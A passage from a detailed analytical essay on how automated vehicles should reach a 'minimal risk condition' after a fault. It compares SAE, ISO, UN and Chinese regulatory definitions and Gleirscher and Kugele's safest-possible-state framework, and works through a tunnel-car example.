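The June 2020 version added a requirement that the vehicle stop and replaced minimising risk with reducing it. A car that halted in a fast lane when it could have reached the shoulder would arguably not have met the January definition, because a collision was still more likely than it had to be. The same car could meet the June definition if driving on would have been riskier. The June definition gives risk reduction as the purpose of the stop, so read literally, it doesn't require the stop to reduce the risk.

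BSI discusses location only in its notes. The October 2020 note gives the same two examples as FAME's glossary, the highway car and the urban shuttle, but does not specify which example a developer should follow for a given car.

The wording may have changed again. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle regulations, lists an item called "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026.

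### Choosing between kinds of stop

ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. It gives requirements and test procedures for the two simplest manoeuvres, the straight stop (type 1) and the in-lane stop (type 2), both of which end in a traffic lane. The second part of the standard covers the shoulder stop.

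The difference between the two lane stops matters on a bend. A car that brakes from 80 km/h at 4 m/s² travels 62 metres before it stops. If it goes straight on a bend with a 500-metre radius, it ends up almost 4 metres off course, about the width of a lane. An in-lane stop avoids this, but the car must still be able to detect the lane and steer. A shoulder stop demands even more, because the car has to find a free space and cross to it without hitting anyone.

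The ADS selects the type that best suits the state of the vehicle and the traffic, and it can change type during the manoeuvre. ISO gives general principles for this choice but no algorithm. The aim is to stop in the "safest achievable way", which is usually not the quickest, so the car should avoid sudden hard braking. It may break traffic rules where this lowers the risk, for example by stopping in a lane. Collision avoidance keeps running throughout, so a car braking to a halt still reacts to a pedestrian.

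"Safest achievable" sounds close to Gleirscher and Kugele's safest possible state, but every minimal risk manoeuvre in ISO's classification ends in a stop. Once the manoeuvre begins, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A car that waits briefly within its ODD for conditions to change has not begun such a manoeuvre.

ISO leaves out how the ADS detects a failure and how it decides to start the manoeuvre. It says this is because the possible causes are numerous and the industry has no general agreement on how to classify them. This is a large omission for the tunnel car, whose developer first has to decide whether losing one forward sensor is serious enough to end the trip.

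The consortium's paper offers a rough rule for the next decision, where to stop. If the car can still steer, brake, accelerate and detect objects well enough, it should leave the traffic lane and park. If not, it should stop in its path. The paper lists cases in which a stop in the path may be the best or only choice:

- Stop-and-go traffic keeps the car from the roadside until its reserve power is nearly exhausted.
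- An axle breaks.
- Several redundant sensors contradict one another.
- Sudden heavy snow or a flood makes the road ahead impassable.

The consortium asked standards bodies to develop criteria for when a car should give up trying to park and stop where it is.

Some stops in the path count as failure mitigation rather than minimal risk conditions. This applies when the driver is unresponsive, and also when a failure is so severe that the ADS can no longer control the car and a separate vehicle function brakes it to a halt. In one of the consortium's examples, redundant sensors disagree and the ADS commands a stop, which achieves a minimal risk condition. In another, an insect swarm blinds several sensors at once and incapacitates the ADS, so the same stop is failure mitigation. A bystander could not tell the two stops apart, so an inspector would need the car's records to determine which one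 happened.

### What the regulations require

UN Regulation 157 lets drivers activate automated lane keeping systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions, according to the text that MarkLines reproduces. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. An active system must manage every situation, including failures. Motorway traffic moving at up to 60 km/h is usually congested, and Koopman finds a stop in the lane most tolerable in slow traffic. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in about 35 metres.

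The European Union approves fully automated vehicles under separate rules, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The European Commission has since amended these rules, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

The broadest rules are the UN regulations that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved on 24 June 2026. The forum voted on the same requirements twice because its members belong to two different treaties, producing UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 agreement. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and all of them agreed. These countries accept one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell an approved car in all of them without further checks. Thirteen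 countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the regulation under the 1998 agreement, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

Regulation 185 is still formally a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object within six months. It can't enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected this to take about a month from the vote. The process for Global Technical Regulation 26 is looser. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, countries should either start the process of bringing all or part of such a regulation into national law or explain in writing why they cannot.

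The rules cover normal driving, critical situations and failures. According to Consumer Reports (2026), which commented on the draft for American regulators, the rules' aims include that the ADS should manage the edges of its ODD safely, fall back where necessary and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system and a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

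According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the regulations rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This weakens the argument that a stop is testable and the same for everyone. Regulators could test stops uniformly, but under the UN rules manufacturers mostly have to show that their own fallback is good enough. Drafting papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) include a European Commission proposal on how many fallback tests are "sufficient", which would have manufacturers explain their choice of scenarios and the total number. The Commission removed an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size.

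The global regulation does set one number, a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s², which appears in two rows of an annex table that mention fallback.

The same two rows contain a change of terminology from May 2026, when the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" and did the same in Regulation 185. The summaries of these edits give no reason. "Mitigated risk condition" already appeared elsewhere in the draft in April, so the May edits made the wording more consistent. In ordinary English, "minimal" suggests the lowest risk attainable, whereas "mitigated" only suggests a lower risk than before.

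GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020) records that a UN expert group chose "minimal" over "minimum" in 2020 because the manoeuvre responds to road conditions and the best available solutions. The word "minimum" would have implied a single fixed minimum. This reasoning does not directly explain the change to "mitigated" six years later.

Draft guidance on the UN rules gives the clearest description of the end state. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the performance requirements determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how. Under the guidance, the vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. How it reaches this state is expected to vary with the situation and the system's capabilities. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation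 document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The guidance is intended only to explain the regulations, not to create new obligations.

China's mandatory standard is more specific about location. Regulators published GB 44721:2026 on 30 July 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs gives 1 July 2027 as the date from which it applies to new vehicle types. If the person on standby in a level 3 car fails to take over, the car must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic, so even a level 3 system must be able to change lanes. The car may stop in its current lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a level 4 vehicle must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Someone still has to decide which failures count as severe. Of these rules, the Chinese standard comes closest to requiring a fully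 defined stop, because it gives an order of preference for where the vehicle stops as well as requiring it to stand still.

### Attainable and expected stops

Smith's essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that the term "minimal risk condition" covers two ideas that standards should separate. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the vehicle can reach given the limits of the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings, regardless of any weakness in the ADS. Three examples, all with level 4 systems, show the difference.

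| Event | Attainable stop | Expected stop | Has the ADS failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | In the lane | In the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, so the ADS cannot tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear | In the lane | On the shoulder | Yes |

In the first two cases, even a perfect ADS could not have done better. In the third, the road and the rest of the car would have allowed a stop on the shoulder, and only the ADS prevented it. Under J3016, the minimal risk condition can vary with the type of system failure, so the stop after the deer strike can count as a success.

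Smith mainly argues that the existing definition makes level 4 circular. Suppose an ADS can only stop in its current lane. If the minimal risk condition is whatever state the ADS can reach, then stopping in the lane is its minimal risk condition, and the ADS always achieves it. A system that reliably reaches a minimal risk condition without human help is by definition level 4. Every level 3 system that stops in its lane when the driver ignores a request to take over would then become level 4, and level 3 would disappear.

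The expected condition is a minimum requirement that does not depend on the design, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by building a worse system. The vehicle must stop outside an active traffic lane unless the surroundings, or a part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevent it. If the main power supply fails and the ADS has too little backup power to reach the shoulder, the vehicle should still have stopped there.

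Smith concedes that the proposal requires a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, and that a car designed from the start for automation may have no clear one. Engineers could disagree about whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS, and whether the answer changes if an ordinary car has the same part. Smith replies that J3016 already relies on this line when it defines a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS.

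Defenders of the existing definition could also reply that if only reaching the shoulder counts as success, engineers might program a car with impaired sensors to cross two lanes of traffic to get there. The consortium accepts a stop in the path as valid when redundant sensors contradict one another, although Smith would presumably call this a failure of the ADS. But Smith's expected condition is a standard for judging the system, and it does not require the car to attempt a maneuver it can't perform safely. The car should still reduce the risk as far as it can, and stopping in its path may be the right decision even if it counts as a failure. Such failures may be acceptable if they are rare enough.

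On balance, the distinction improves the case for a defined stop. It keeps an end state that anyone can observe and adds a minimum requirement for the location. But it makes checking harder, because an investigator would have to determine where a properly working ADS could have taken the car. Smith has also proposed a ranking of possible stops that would give the investigator a starting point. It runs from stopping in place to a narrow shoulder, a wide shoulder, a parking lot or the entrance of a hospital emergency department.

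### Stops in unsafe places

The UN rules require manufacturers to report certain events after their vehicles go on sale, including an ADS's failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. In April 2026, SAE International proposed changes to the text of this requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE's rationale is that the regulation does not require a report when the vehicle achieves the condition but stops in an unsafe location, or when conflicts occur along the way. SAE also notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe stop location.

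Suppose a car stops just beyond a blind bend, and the next driver swerves and narrowly misses it. Because the car stopped, it achieved the condition, and the manufacturer would have no failure to report under this heading. SAE identified this gap in its comment but did not necessarily want to close it. Its revised text kept the existing list of four reportable circumstances, and SAE may only have wanted to stop the guidance from going further than the regulation.

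In a second paper, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises, SAE stated that an ADS leaving its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not the system depends on a person to take over. SAE was correcting a suggestion that systems without such a person could meet a lower standard. The requirement is hard to enforce without a definition of a safe location, and it is in tension with ISO's view that a minimal risk manoeuvre may break traffic rules to lower the risk.

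Regulators would also learn about some bad stops through other provisions. If another car hits the stationary vehicle, the collision itself may be reportable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation thinks the reporting thresholds for collisions are already too broad, because they include any injury that needs medical attention and any vehicle that needs towing. A badly placed stop might also breach the rule against unreasonable disruption to traffic, which matters because driverless cars have blocked roads by stopping. But these provisions might not cover a near miss behind a stopped car, even though regulators could learn of a danger from near misses before someone dies.

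None of the later changes on record closed the gap. The drafting group listed three accepted proposals for minor amendments in the months before the vote, and SAE's paper is not among them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) describes the final changes to Regulation 185's fallback and data-recording requirements but does not mention stop locations or reports about them. The later guidance on end states lists a stop in the lane as one acceptable example but does not explain when a lane would be unsafe. The experts had also planned to explain how fallback might differ between systems with and without a person on standby, but left this to the next phase of their work. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this phase should include at least two rounds of amendments.

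A reasonable argument against defining unsafe locations too quickly is that the same stretch of shoulder may be safe at noon and dangerous at night in fog, so a fixed list would omit some and wrongly include others. Consumer Reports suggests incident reporting that would not need such a list. It says reports should state whether the ADS had left its ODD, whether it had started a move to a minimal risk condition and whether anyone assisted it remotely. It also wants manufacturers to report the distance driven with the ADS engaged, since a count of incidents means little without it. Regulators could then look for patterns in where stops go wrong and decide later which locations are unsafe. The weakness is that a dangerous stop might go unrecorded if it caused no incident.

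### What the car in the tunnel should do

In the simplest version of this view, the tunnel car should make an in-lane stop. Its steering works, so it can follow the lane while it brakes. Once it has stopped, it applies the parking brake, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. This would satisfy J3016's 2021 definition, and the draft UN guidance includes a stop in the lane among its examples. Stopping there would also leave the car exposed to traffic from behind.

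Driving out of the tunnel and parking beyond the exit would satisfy the same documents. It is also the expected stop by Smith's test, because only the ADS is damaged and a healthy ADS could drive to the exit. By that test, if the car stops in the tunnel, its ADS has failed, even if the damaged ADS could do no better.

The consortium would have the car park outside the lane if it can still detect objects well enough. The developer must define "well enough" beforehand. At 40 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. A developer might therefore program the car to slow to 40 km/h and continue to the exit if its remaining sensors can reliably detect a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead, and to stop in its lane if they can't. Engineers could test this rule on a track, and an inspector could check it. But the rule depends only on what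 is in front of the car, so the car would make the same choice whether the tunnel behind it was empty or a lorry was following closely.

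## The view that the vehicle should reach the safest state still available

If a car is to respond differently when a lorry is close behind, its safety goal has to be based on a comparison of the states the car can reach. Gleirscher and Kugele's goal is that the vehicle can always reach a safest possible state, judged against the hazards that engineers have identified and that are present in the operational situation. The goal doesn't require the car to stop, so the safest possible state could be a parked car, a car crawling along with its hazard lights on, or a car that a person has taken over.

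Gleirscher and Kugele's earlier abstract, *Reaching Safe States in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (2016), discussed how fail-safe strategies could bring a car to a safe state. They presented the fuller framework at a NASA symposium on formal methods in 2017. It is meant for a planner, a high-level controller that detects hazards while the car is driving and chooses a response. They expect vendors to take on more of the risk as automation increases, and therefore to need verified controllers.

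### Phases, risk states and the order between them

The framework is a map of what can go wrong and what the car can do about it. Each hazard has four kinds of phase:

- Inactive, written 0: the hazard is absent.
- Active, written e: something has triggered the hazard, for example a sensor has broken.
- Mitigated, written m₁, m₂ and so on: the car has responded. There is one such phase for each response that the engineers have designed.
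- Mishap, written eₘ: the hazard has contributed to harm.

A hazard with n possible responses therefore has n + 3 phases. A broken sensor normally stays broken until the car reaches a workshop, so on the road the car can mitigate the fault but can't make it inactive again.

A risk state, written σ, lists the phase of every hazard at one moment. Suppose the hazards are a sensor fault and a software fault, in that order. Then (e, 0) means the sensor has failed and the software is fine, and (m₂, 0) means the car has used its second kind of response to the sensor fault.

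Actions move the car from one risk state to another. An action that leads to a worse state is an endangerment, and one that leads to a better state is a mitigation. Either can come from the vehicle, the driver or the road environment. For instance, a driver who looks away endangers the car, and one who brakes for an obstacle mitigates a hazard.

"Worse" and "better" refer to what Gleirscher and Kugele call the mitigation order. For a single hazard, a mishap is worst, then the active phase, then any mitigated phase, and the inactive phase is best. The order doesn't rank the mitigated phases m₁ and m₂ against each other. For whole states, σ′ is at least as good as σ if every hazard's phase in σ′ is at least as good as its phase in σ. So (m₁, 0) is better than (e, 0), because one hazard has improved and the other hasn't changed. This is a partial order, because it doesn't rank some pairs of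 states, such as (m₁, e) and (e, m₁), each of which is better for one hazard and worse for the other.

The states and transitions together form a risk structure. Engineers can weight it with the probability of each endangerment or mitigation, the time or energy a mitigation takes, and the severity of a mishap (marginal, critical or fatal). They build the structure in rounds. In each round they add the hazards that could arise in the states found so far, then the technically possible responses, and they stop when a round adds nothing new.

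### The formal definition

Each risk structure applies to one operational situation, which consists of an initial region and an invariant. The initial region is the set of risk states in which the analysis begins. The invariant is a condition that remains true throughout, such as "the car is taking an exit in a tunnel". It keeps the analysis small because engineers can ignore everything that can't happen while it holds.

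Let σ be the current risk state, and let reach(σ) be the set of states that the car can get to from σ without any endangerment along the way. This set always includes σ itself. A state σ′ is a safest possible state if

there is no state σ″ in reach(σ) such that σ′ < σ″,

where < means "is worse than" in the mitigation order. In other words, the car can't reach anything that is better than σ′.

As written, the formula doesn't require σ′ to be in reach(σ), so the state in which every hazard is inactive would always qualify, even if the car couldn't reach it. Gleirscher and Kugele clearly intend this requirement, since they also require the controller to find and complete a shortest plan from σ to σ′.

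### Two faults and a distracted driver

Gleirscher and Kugele apply the definition to their car at the tunnel exit. The invariant covers the route, the seated driver and the crossing ahead, but not the speed range. At the start the autopilot is driving and no hazard is active.

They then add three hazards, one at a time. Hazard A is a fault in one of the autopilot's sensors. Hazard L is a software fault in the reduced lane-keeping aid that serves as the autopilot's backup. Hazard R is a slower reaction by the driver, who looks sideways and takes both hands off the wheel.

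| Hazard | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A₁: the autopilot degrades to ordinary driver assistance | The backup lane keeping and cruise control are active |
| A | A₂: cruise control switches off and the driver takes over | The driver has control, with some assistance still active |
| A | A₃: the autopilot shuts down and the driver takes over | The driver has control without the autopilot |
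| L | The assistance shuts down, then warns the driver | The driver has control |
| L | Everything shuts down, with an immediate handover | The driver has control |
| L | The car warns the driver and makes a normal stop | The car is stationary |

The stop appears only in the third round, after R has made the driver less dependable.

The illustrative probabilities are 0.01 for A and 0.02 for L, with no unit of time. The high-speed collision that A and L can cause together is rated as fatal.

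Suppose A has just happened. Response A₁ keeps the automation running, but the car now depends on the lane-keeping aid that L would disable, so one more fault could lead to the fatal collision. After A₂ or A₃, the driver is steering, and driver assistance can no longer cause that collision. Gleirscher and Kugele therefore rate the remaining risk after A₂ and A₃ as marginal.

They conclude that A₂ is a safest possible state after A because the only better phase for A is "inactive". That phase would require a working sensor, and nobody can repair the sensor while the car is leaving a tunnel. If the map included a repair in this situation, A₂ would no longer qualify.

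This conclusion comes before the third round, in which the driver may be distracted. The published excerpt of that round lists eight new states that include R, but none combines a completed handover after A with a slow driver. We would need that state to judge whether handing over is still a good idea. When nobody in the car is ready to drive, A₁ is the only response left and therefore the safest possible state.

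### Several safest states at once

Gleirscher and Kugele call A₂ "a" safest possible state, not the only one. The order doesn't rank different mitigations of the same hazard, so A₁ and A₃ also satisfy the formula, even though one of the three responses leaves the car one fault away from a fatal collision and the other two don't.

A rule for simplifying the map could hide the difference, because it treats two states as equivalent if the same hazards have occurred in both and the same ones have been dealt with. Gleirscher and Kugele use it to merge A₂ with A₃, but applied literally, it would also merge them with A₁.

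A planner therefore needs another way to choose. Gleirscher and Kugele provide one in the risk priority, which combines the probability of a mishap with its severity:

rp(σ) = Pr(σ leads to a mishap in M) × (severity of the mildest mishap in M that is reachable from σ).

Here M is the set of mishaps the analyst wants to consider, and Pr is the probability that the car eventually ends up in one of them. Severity is a class rather than a number, so the paper defines a special multiplication for it.

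Using the severity of the mildest mishap is an odd choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a marginal mishap has a severity of 1 and a fatal one has a severity of 100. A car stopped in a tunnel lane has a 1% chance of a fatal rear-end crash, so its risk priority is 0.01 × 100 = 1. An engineer then notices that the car also has a 5% chance of being scraped during recovery, a mishap with a severity of 1. The probability of some mishap rises to 6%, but the severity used in the calculation falls to 1, so the risk priority falls to 0.06. The stop now appears about 17 times safer because the engineer found another danger. Adding up probability times severity for each mishap would have given 1.05, slightly worse than before.

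The definition allows M to be any set of mishaps, so analysts can avoid this by calculating the risk priority for one mishap at a time. But they would then have several numbers for each state and still need a rule for combining them.

### Why the safest state may not be safe

The goal places no limit on risk. Since reach(σ) always includes the current state and the map is finite, reach(σ) must contain at least one state with no safer reachable alternative. Every car therefore has a safest possible state. If a car has no fallback, that is the state it is already in. This resembles the circularity that Smith found in the definition of level 4.

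Gleirscher and Kugele can reply that the goal comes with a method. When engineers build the map, they have to look for a response to every hazard, and if they can't find one, they can change the design, for example by adding a redundant computer. This is probably the framework's most practical benefit, and it holds even if the car doesn't use the map while driving. But engineers can't determine from the method alone when the design is safe enough, because that requires a threshold for acceptable risk.

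Which state counts as "safest" also depends on which hazards the engineers have identified. Missing a hazardous event in a HARA leaves out one safety goal, whereas missing a hazard in the map may lead the planner to choose the wrong state. For example, a map that omits traffic from behind would show no drawbacks to stopping in a tunnel lane. Gleirscher and Kugele acknowledge that the map shows a mitigation's harmful side effects only if engineers list them as hazards.

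Even when they do, such a response fits awkwardly into the framework. Stopping in the lane reduces one hazard (the car can't drive into anything) but increases another (other vehicles can drive into it). The new state is neither better nor worse than the old one in the mitigation order, so by definition the stop is neither a mitigation nor an endangerment. Many real fallback manoeuvres involve similar trade-offs.

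The formula has a similar problem when the route to a safer state involves some danger. It excludes endangerments from reach(σ), which makes sense for faults, since no planner should count on a state that the car can reach only if something else breaks. But a car in the fast lane may have to cross a lane of traffic to get to the shoulder. If the crossing counts as an endangerment in the map, the shoulder is out of reach, and a stop in the fast lane could qualify as the safest possible state. In their plans for future work, Gleirscher and Kugele would accept endangerments that don't raise the risk priority, and they suggest that even this condition may need relaxing in practice.

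Finally, the formula does not account for how likely a mitigation is to succeed. In the tunnel example, response A₃ has an illustrative probability of 0.5, yet the formula treats the state it leads to as fully reachable. A planner using only the formula could choose a handover that fails half the time over a slightly less safe state the car is certain to reach. However, Gleirscher and Kugele propose that the planner use the weights to search for the lowest-risk paths, so it can account for the probabilities at that stage.

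### When the car leaves the tunnel

Which option is safer can depend on the road. In an invented example, a car in a tunnel has lost a forward sensor and can either stop or continue slowly. Both options mitigate the sensor fault. Beyond the tunnel there is a hard shoulder, and after that a crossing where the damaged car might not detect a pedestrian in time.

| Situation and option | Sensor fault | Danger from behind | Danger at the crossing |
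|---|---|---|---|
| In the tunnel: stop in the lane | Mitigated | Active | Inactive |
| In the tunnel: continue slowly | Mitigated | Inactive | Inactive |
| After the exit: stop on the shoulder | Mitigated | Inactive | Inactive |
| After the exit: continue slowly | Mitigated | Inactive | Active |

In the tunnel, continuing is better than stopping because it avoids the danger from behind and is no worse in any other respect. After the exit, stopping is better, even though the car's fault is the same.

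A sensible engineer would combine the two answers and have the vehicle drive out slowly and park on the shoulder. But neither map contains that plan, because each covers only one situation. A vehicle that always heads for the safest state in its current map could also drive past a good stopping place and onto a stretch of road where every option is worse.

Gleirscher and Kugele left switching between situations to future work. They wanted the car to generate a map for each situation as it arises and to use a second model to move from one map to the next.

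In a follow-up the same year, *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, Gleirscher (2017) took a first step by treating a journey as a sequence of driving situations, such as leaving a car park, overtaking or leaving a tunnel, with rules for which can follow which. A mitigation can move the car from one situation to another. For instance, an emergency stop for lack of fuel while overtaking might end in the situation "halt", or possibly in one that the engineers haven't modelled yet.

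The follow-up also introduced YAP, short for "yet another planner", a program that generates the maps. For general driving at level 4, Gleirscher combined ten causal factors, including low fuel, a shortage of electric power, a sensor fault and an inattentive driver. YAP found 7,128 reachable states and 51,984 transitions. Keeping only the ways the car can get directly into a dangerous state reduced this to 112 states and 372 transitions.

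A team of engineers could go through 112 states by hand, so the smaller map is useful for finding which combinations of hazards need a response. But it doesn't contain the responses, so a planner would still need the larger map or something like it. The maps also grow quickly as factors are added. If each factor had only three phases, ten factors would allow 59,049 combinations, and an eleventh would triple that number.

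Engineers can shrink a map by specifying that one hazard requires another, causes it, prevents it or makes it irrelevant. In Gleirscher's example, a collision requires a near-collision, which requires an obstacle in the car's path.

Gleirscher points out that the last of these constraints prevents the model from representing passive near-collisions, in which another vehicle almost hits the car. The model therefore leaves out the main danger of stopping in a tunnel lane, though Gleirscher says an extra causal factor could add it.

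YAP can also simulate journeys. In one run, a car went from a traffic jam to general level 4 driving and then to a tunnel exit, where the map had 3,606 states and 15,337 transitions. These runs followed random paths to check whether the model was plausible. They didn't show that a planner could bring a car safely from one situation to the next, and the model contained no probabilities.

### A ranking without gaps

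Gleirscher kept the original aim in a later German Research Foundation (DFG) project, *Prüfbare Erreichung von prüfbar sichersten Zuständen autonomer Maschinen in seltenen Szenarien* ("Verifiably reaching verifiably safest states of autonomous machines in rare scenarios").

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) gives a way to compare any two states. Each hazard has a severity interval, which runs from the least to the most severe consequence that engineers expect. A state's interval runs from the lowest to the highest value among its active hazards. One state ranks as better than another if its interval is lower than the other's or lies inside it, since a narrower interval means less uncertainty. For example, a state with consequences between 4 and 5 ranks as better than one with consequences between 1 and 6.

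In every case, this rule amounts to comparing the worst consequences. This corrects the weakness of the risk priority, which considered only the mildest mishap. The rule also allows Gleirscher to distinguish two meanings of "safest". A state is regionally safest if no reachable state is safer in the partial order, and there may be several such states. Severity intervals always give a single best level, which Gleirscher calls globally safest, although more than one state may share it.

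The ranking alone still wouldn't settle the tunnel case. Only active hazards contribute to a state's interval, so if stopping and driving slowly both mitigate the sensor fault, they tie unless engineers have listed the traffic behind as a separate hazard. Severities also don't add up, so two active hazards that could each injure one person produce the same interval as one of them alone, unless the engineers define a third hazard for the combination and give it a higher severity.

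Gleirscher also raises an ethical objection to complete rankings. A machine that always picks the state with the least severe expected outcome applies a form of negative utilitarianism, the view that one should minimise harm, and would resolve a trolley problem (a forced choice between harming different people) the same way. Critics of utilitarianism doubt that anyone can predict consequences well enough for this. Gleirscher suggests adding conservative rules that take effect before the car has only bad options. For the tunnel car, such a rule might be to keep a larger distance from other traffic in any tunnel without a shoulder.

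The partial order avoids some of these judgements by leaving some states unranked, but the car must still choose between them. The planner's rule for choosing determines who bears the risk, even if that rule is only the order in which a programmer listed the options. A published ranking at least allows other people to object to it. *RiskStructures* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and Woodcock, 2021) later presented the framework as a design algebra for risk-aware machines.

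### From a map to a working controller

The later work on controllers dealt with factories instead of roads. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a work cell at a British company where a robot arm and a spot welder share a workbench with a human operator. One hazard is the operator standing close to the welding spot while the machines are running.

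Engineers describe each hazard in YAP together with one or more responses, and score each response. An emergency stop, for example, scores 10 for disrupting production, 2 for nuisance to the operator and 1 for effort. They also enter probabilities, such as a 5% chance that the range finder meant to detect the operator fails, and a 20% chance of an accident if the controller doesn't react in time.

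YAP turns this description into a Markov decision process, a model in which some steps are choices and others happen by chance. PRISM, a program that checks such models, then searches for a policy that specifies what to do in every state. Engineers can ask for the most productive policy that keeps risk below a limit, or for one that makes the best use of the safety controller. This fills the main gap in the original definition, because engineers can now use the scores and probabilities to choose between different mitigations of the same hazard.

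Some of the scores can be relative. Engineers often don't know how risky a particular mode of operation is, but they may know which of two modes is riskier. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) therefore lets them enter only the change in risk between modes. In the robot example, the risk level worsens by 2 when the robot leaves a monitored stop for a mode in which it moves and adjusts its speed to the operator's distance. This would suit the tunnel car, whose engineers might be less confident about the risk of a crawl or a stop than about the crawl being safer.

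Gleirscher and Calinescu tested seven versions of the factory model, adding one critical event each time. The largest had 21,965 states, and PRISM found each policy in less than a minute. For every hazardous state, they calculated the probability that the cell would return to safety without an accident. With policies that focused on the controller's effectiveness and nuisance, this probability was 1 for every hazardous state in six of the seven versions, and at least 0.95 in the other. With policies that focused on productivity, it was zero for the worst hazardous state in four versions.

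PRISM chooses actions for the operator and the machines as well as for the safety controller, so the good results may partly reflect an operator who acts in helpful ways. Gleirscher and Calinescu warn against inferring from such results that the controller is effective. They also had no industrial data, so the probabilities are guesses.

The next step was to check that the software follows the model. In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) generate the controller's code and a set of tests from the same model. The test set is complete, so passing every test proves that the code behaves as the model does, provided that the code has the same number of internal states as the model and checks the same conditions. Engineers can confirm that it does by analysing the code.

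The proof applies only to the model, which Gleirscher and Peleska assume engineers have already checked against the real world. They name autonomous driving as a target, but their example is again the robot cell, where the method is much easier to apply. The factory model needs only four locations for the operator and the robot, the situation stays the same throughout, and a robot arm that stops is very unlikely to be hit from behind. These results show that engineers can derive a controller from a risk map and verify it, but not yet that a car can use one on a public road.

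### The tunnel car under this goal

The tunnel car's engineers would first have to add the danger from behind to their map, because neither published car model includes it. The car would also need working rear sensors, and its choice would then depend on the lorry.

Suppose the lorry is following 25 metres behind at 80 km/h, and its driver copies the car's braking 1.5 seconds later. If the car brakes to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 33 metres, so the lorry hits it. If the car slows only to 40 km/h, the gap shrinks by 17 metres and 8 metres remain. If the remaining sensors are good enough for 40 km/h, the safest possible state is driving towards the exit at that speed with the hazard lights on. Outside the tunnel, the car would switch to a new map and park on the shoulder, if there is one.

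If the road behind is empty, stopping and crawling both mitigate the sensor fault without activating another hazard, and the mitigation order doesn't rank one above the other. The choice then depends on the engineers' weights, which might favour crawling because a vehicle could still enter the tunnel and come upon a stationary car.

The choice can also change on the way. Suppose the remaining forward sensors fail 300 metres before the exit, with the lorry still close behind. If the car drives on, it can't detect what is ahead, and if it stops, the lorry will probably hit it. Each option is better than the other in one respect, so both count as safest possible states under the formula. The weights could rank one above the other, but neither is safe in any ordinary sense.

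## The view that a state is safe only below an accepted level of risk

A car can be in its safest possible state and still be likely to crash, and some engineers would not call that state safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, define a safe state as one "in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". They assume that people accept risk below some threshold, and that a system above it is unsafe. They add that this is purely an engineering perspective, and that the law might require zero risk.

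The definition doesn't mention faults, so it also applies to a car that has none. A fault-free car that drives too fast in fog is not in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues credit this idea to Reschka and Maurer, who argued that an automated vehicle must maintain a safe state even when no fault has occurred. On this view, the car must stay in a safe state for the whole trip, including the fallback. A car that cuts across two busy lanes to reach a quiet lay-by may leave the safe state on the way.

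A car can also lose its safe state while standing still. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a car stopped on the shoulder may not remain safe when the traffic changes.

Even the best available state may exceed the accepted level of risk. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) describe a simulation that several of them ran earlier. In it, a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback was unsafe under their assumptions. If a car can do nothing else when the connection drops, this stop is its safest possible state, even though the risk is above the accepted level.

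### Three standards, three definitions

The standards disagree about whether a minimal risk condition is a safe state. Stolte and colleagues compare ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving (ISO, *Road vehicles*, 2020), with ISO 26262 and the 2021 draft of ISO 21448.

| Document | What a safe state is | Is a minimal risk condition a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | An operating mode, after a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk | The definition doesn't mention it |
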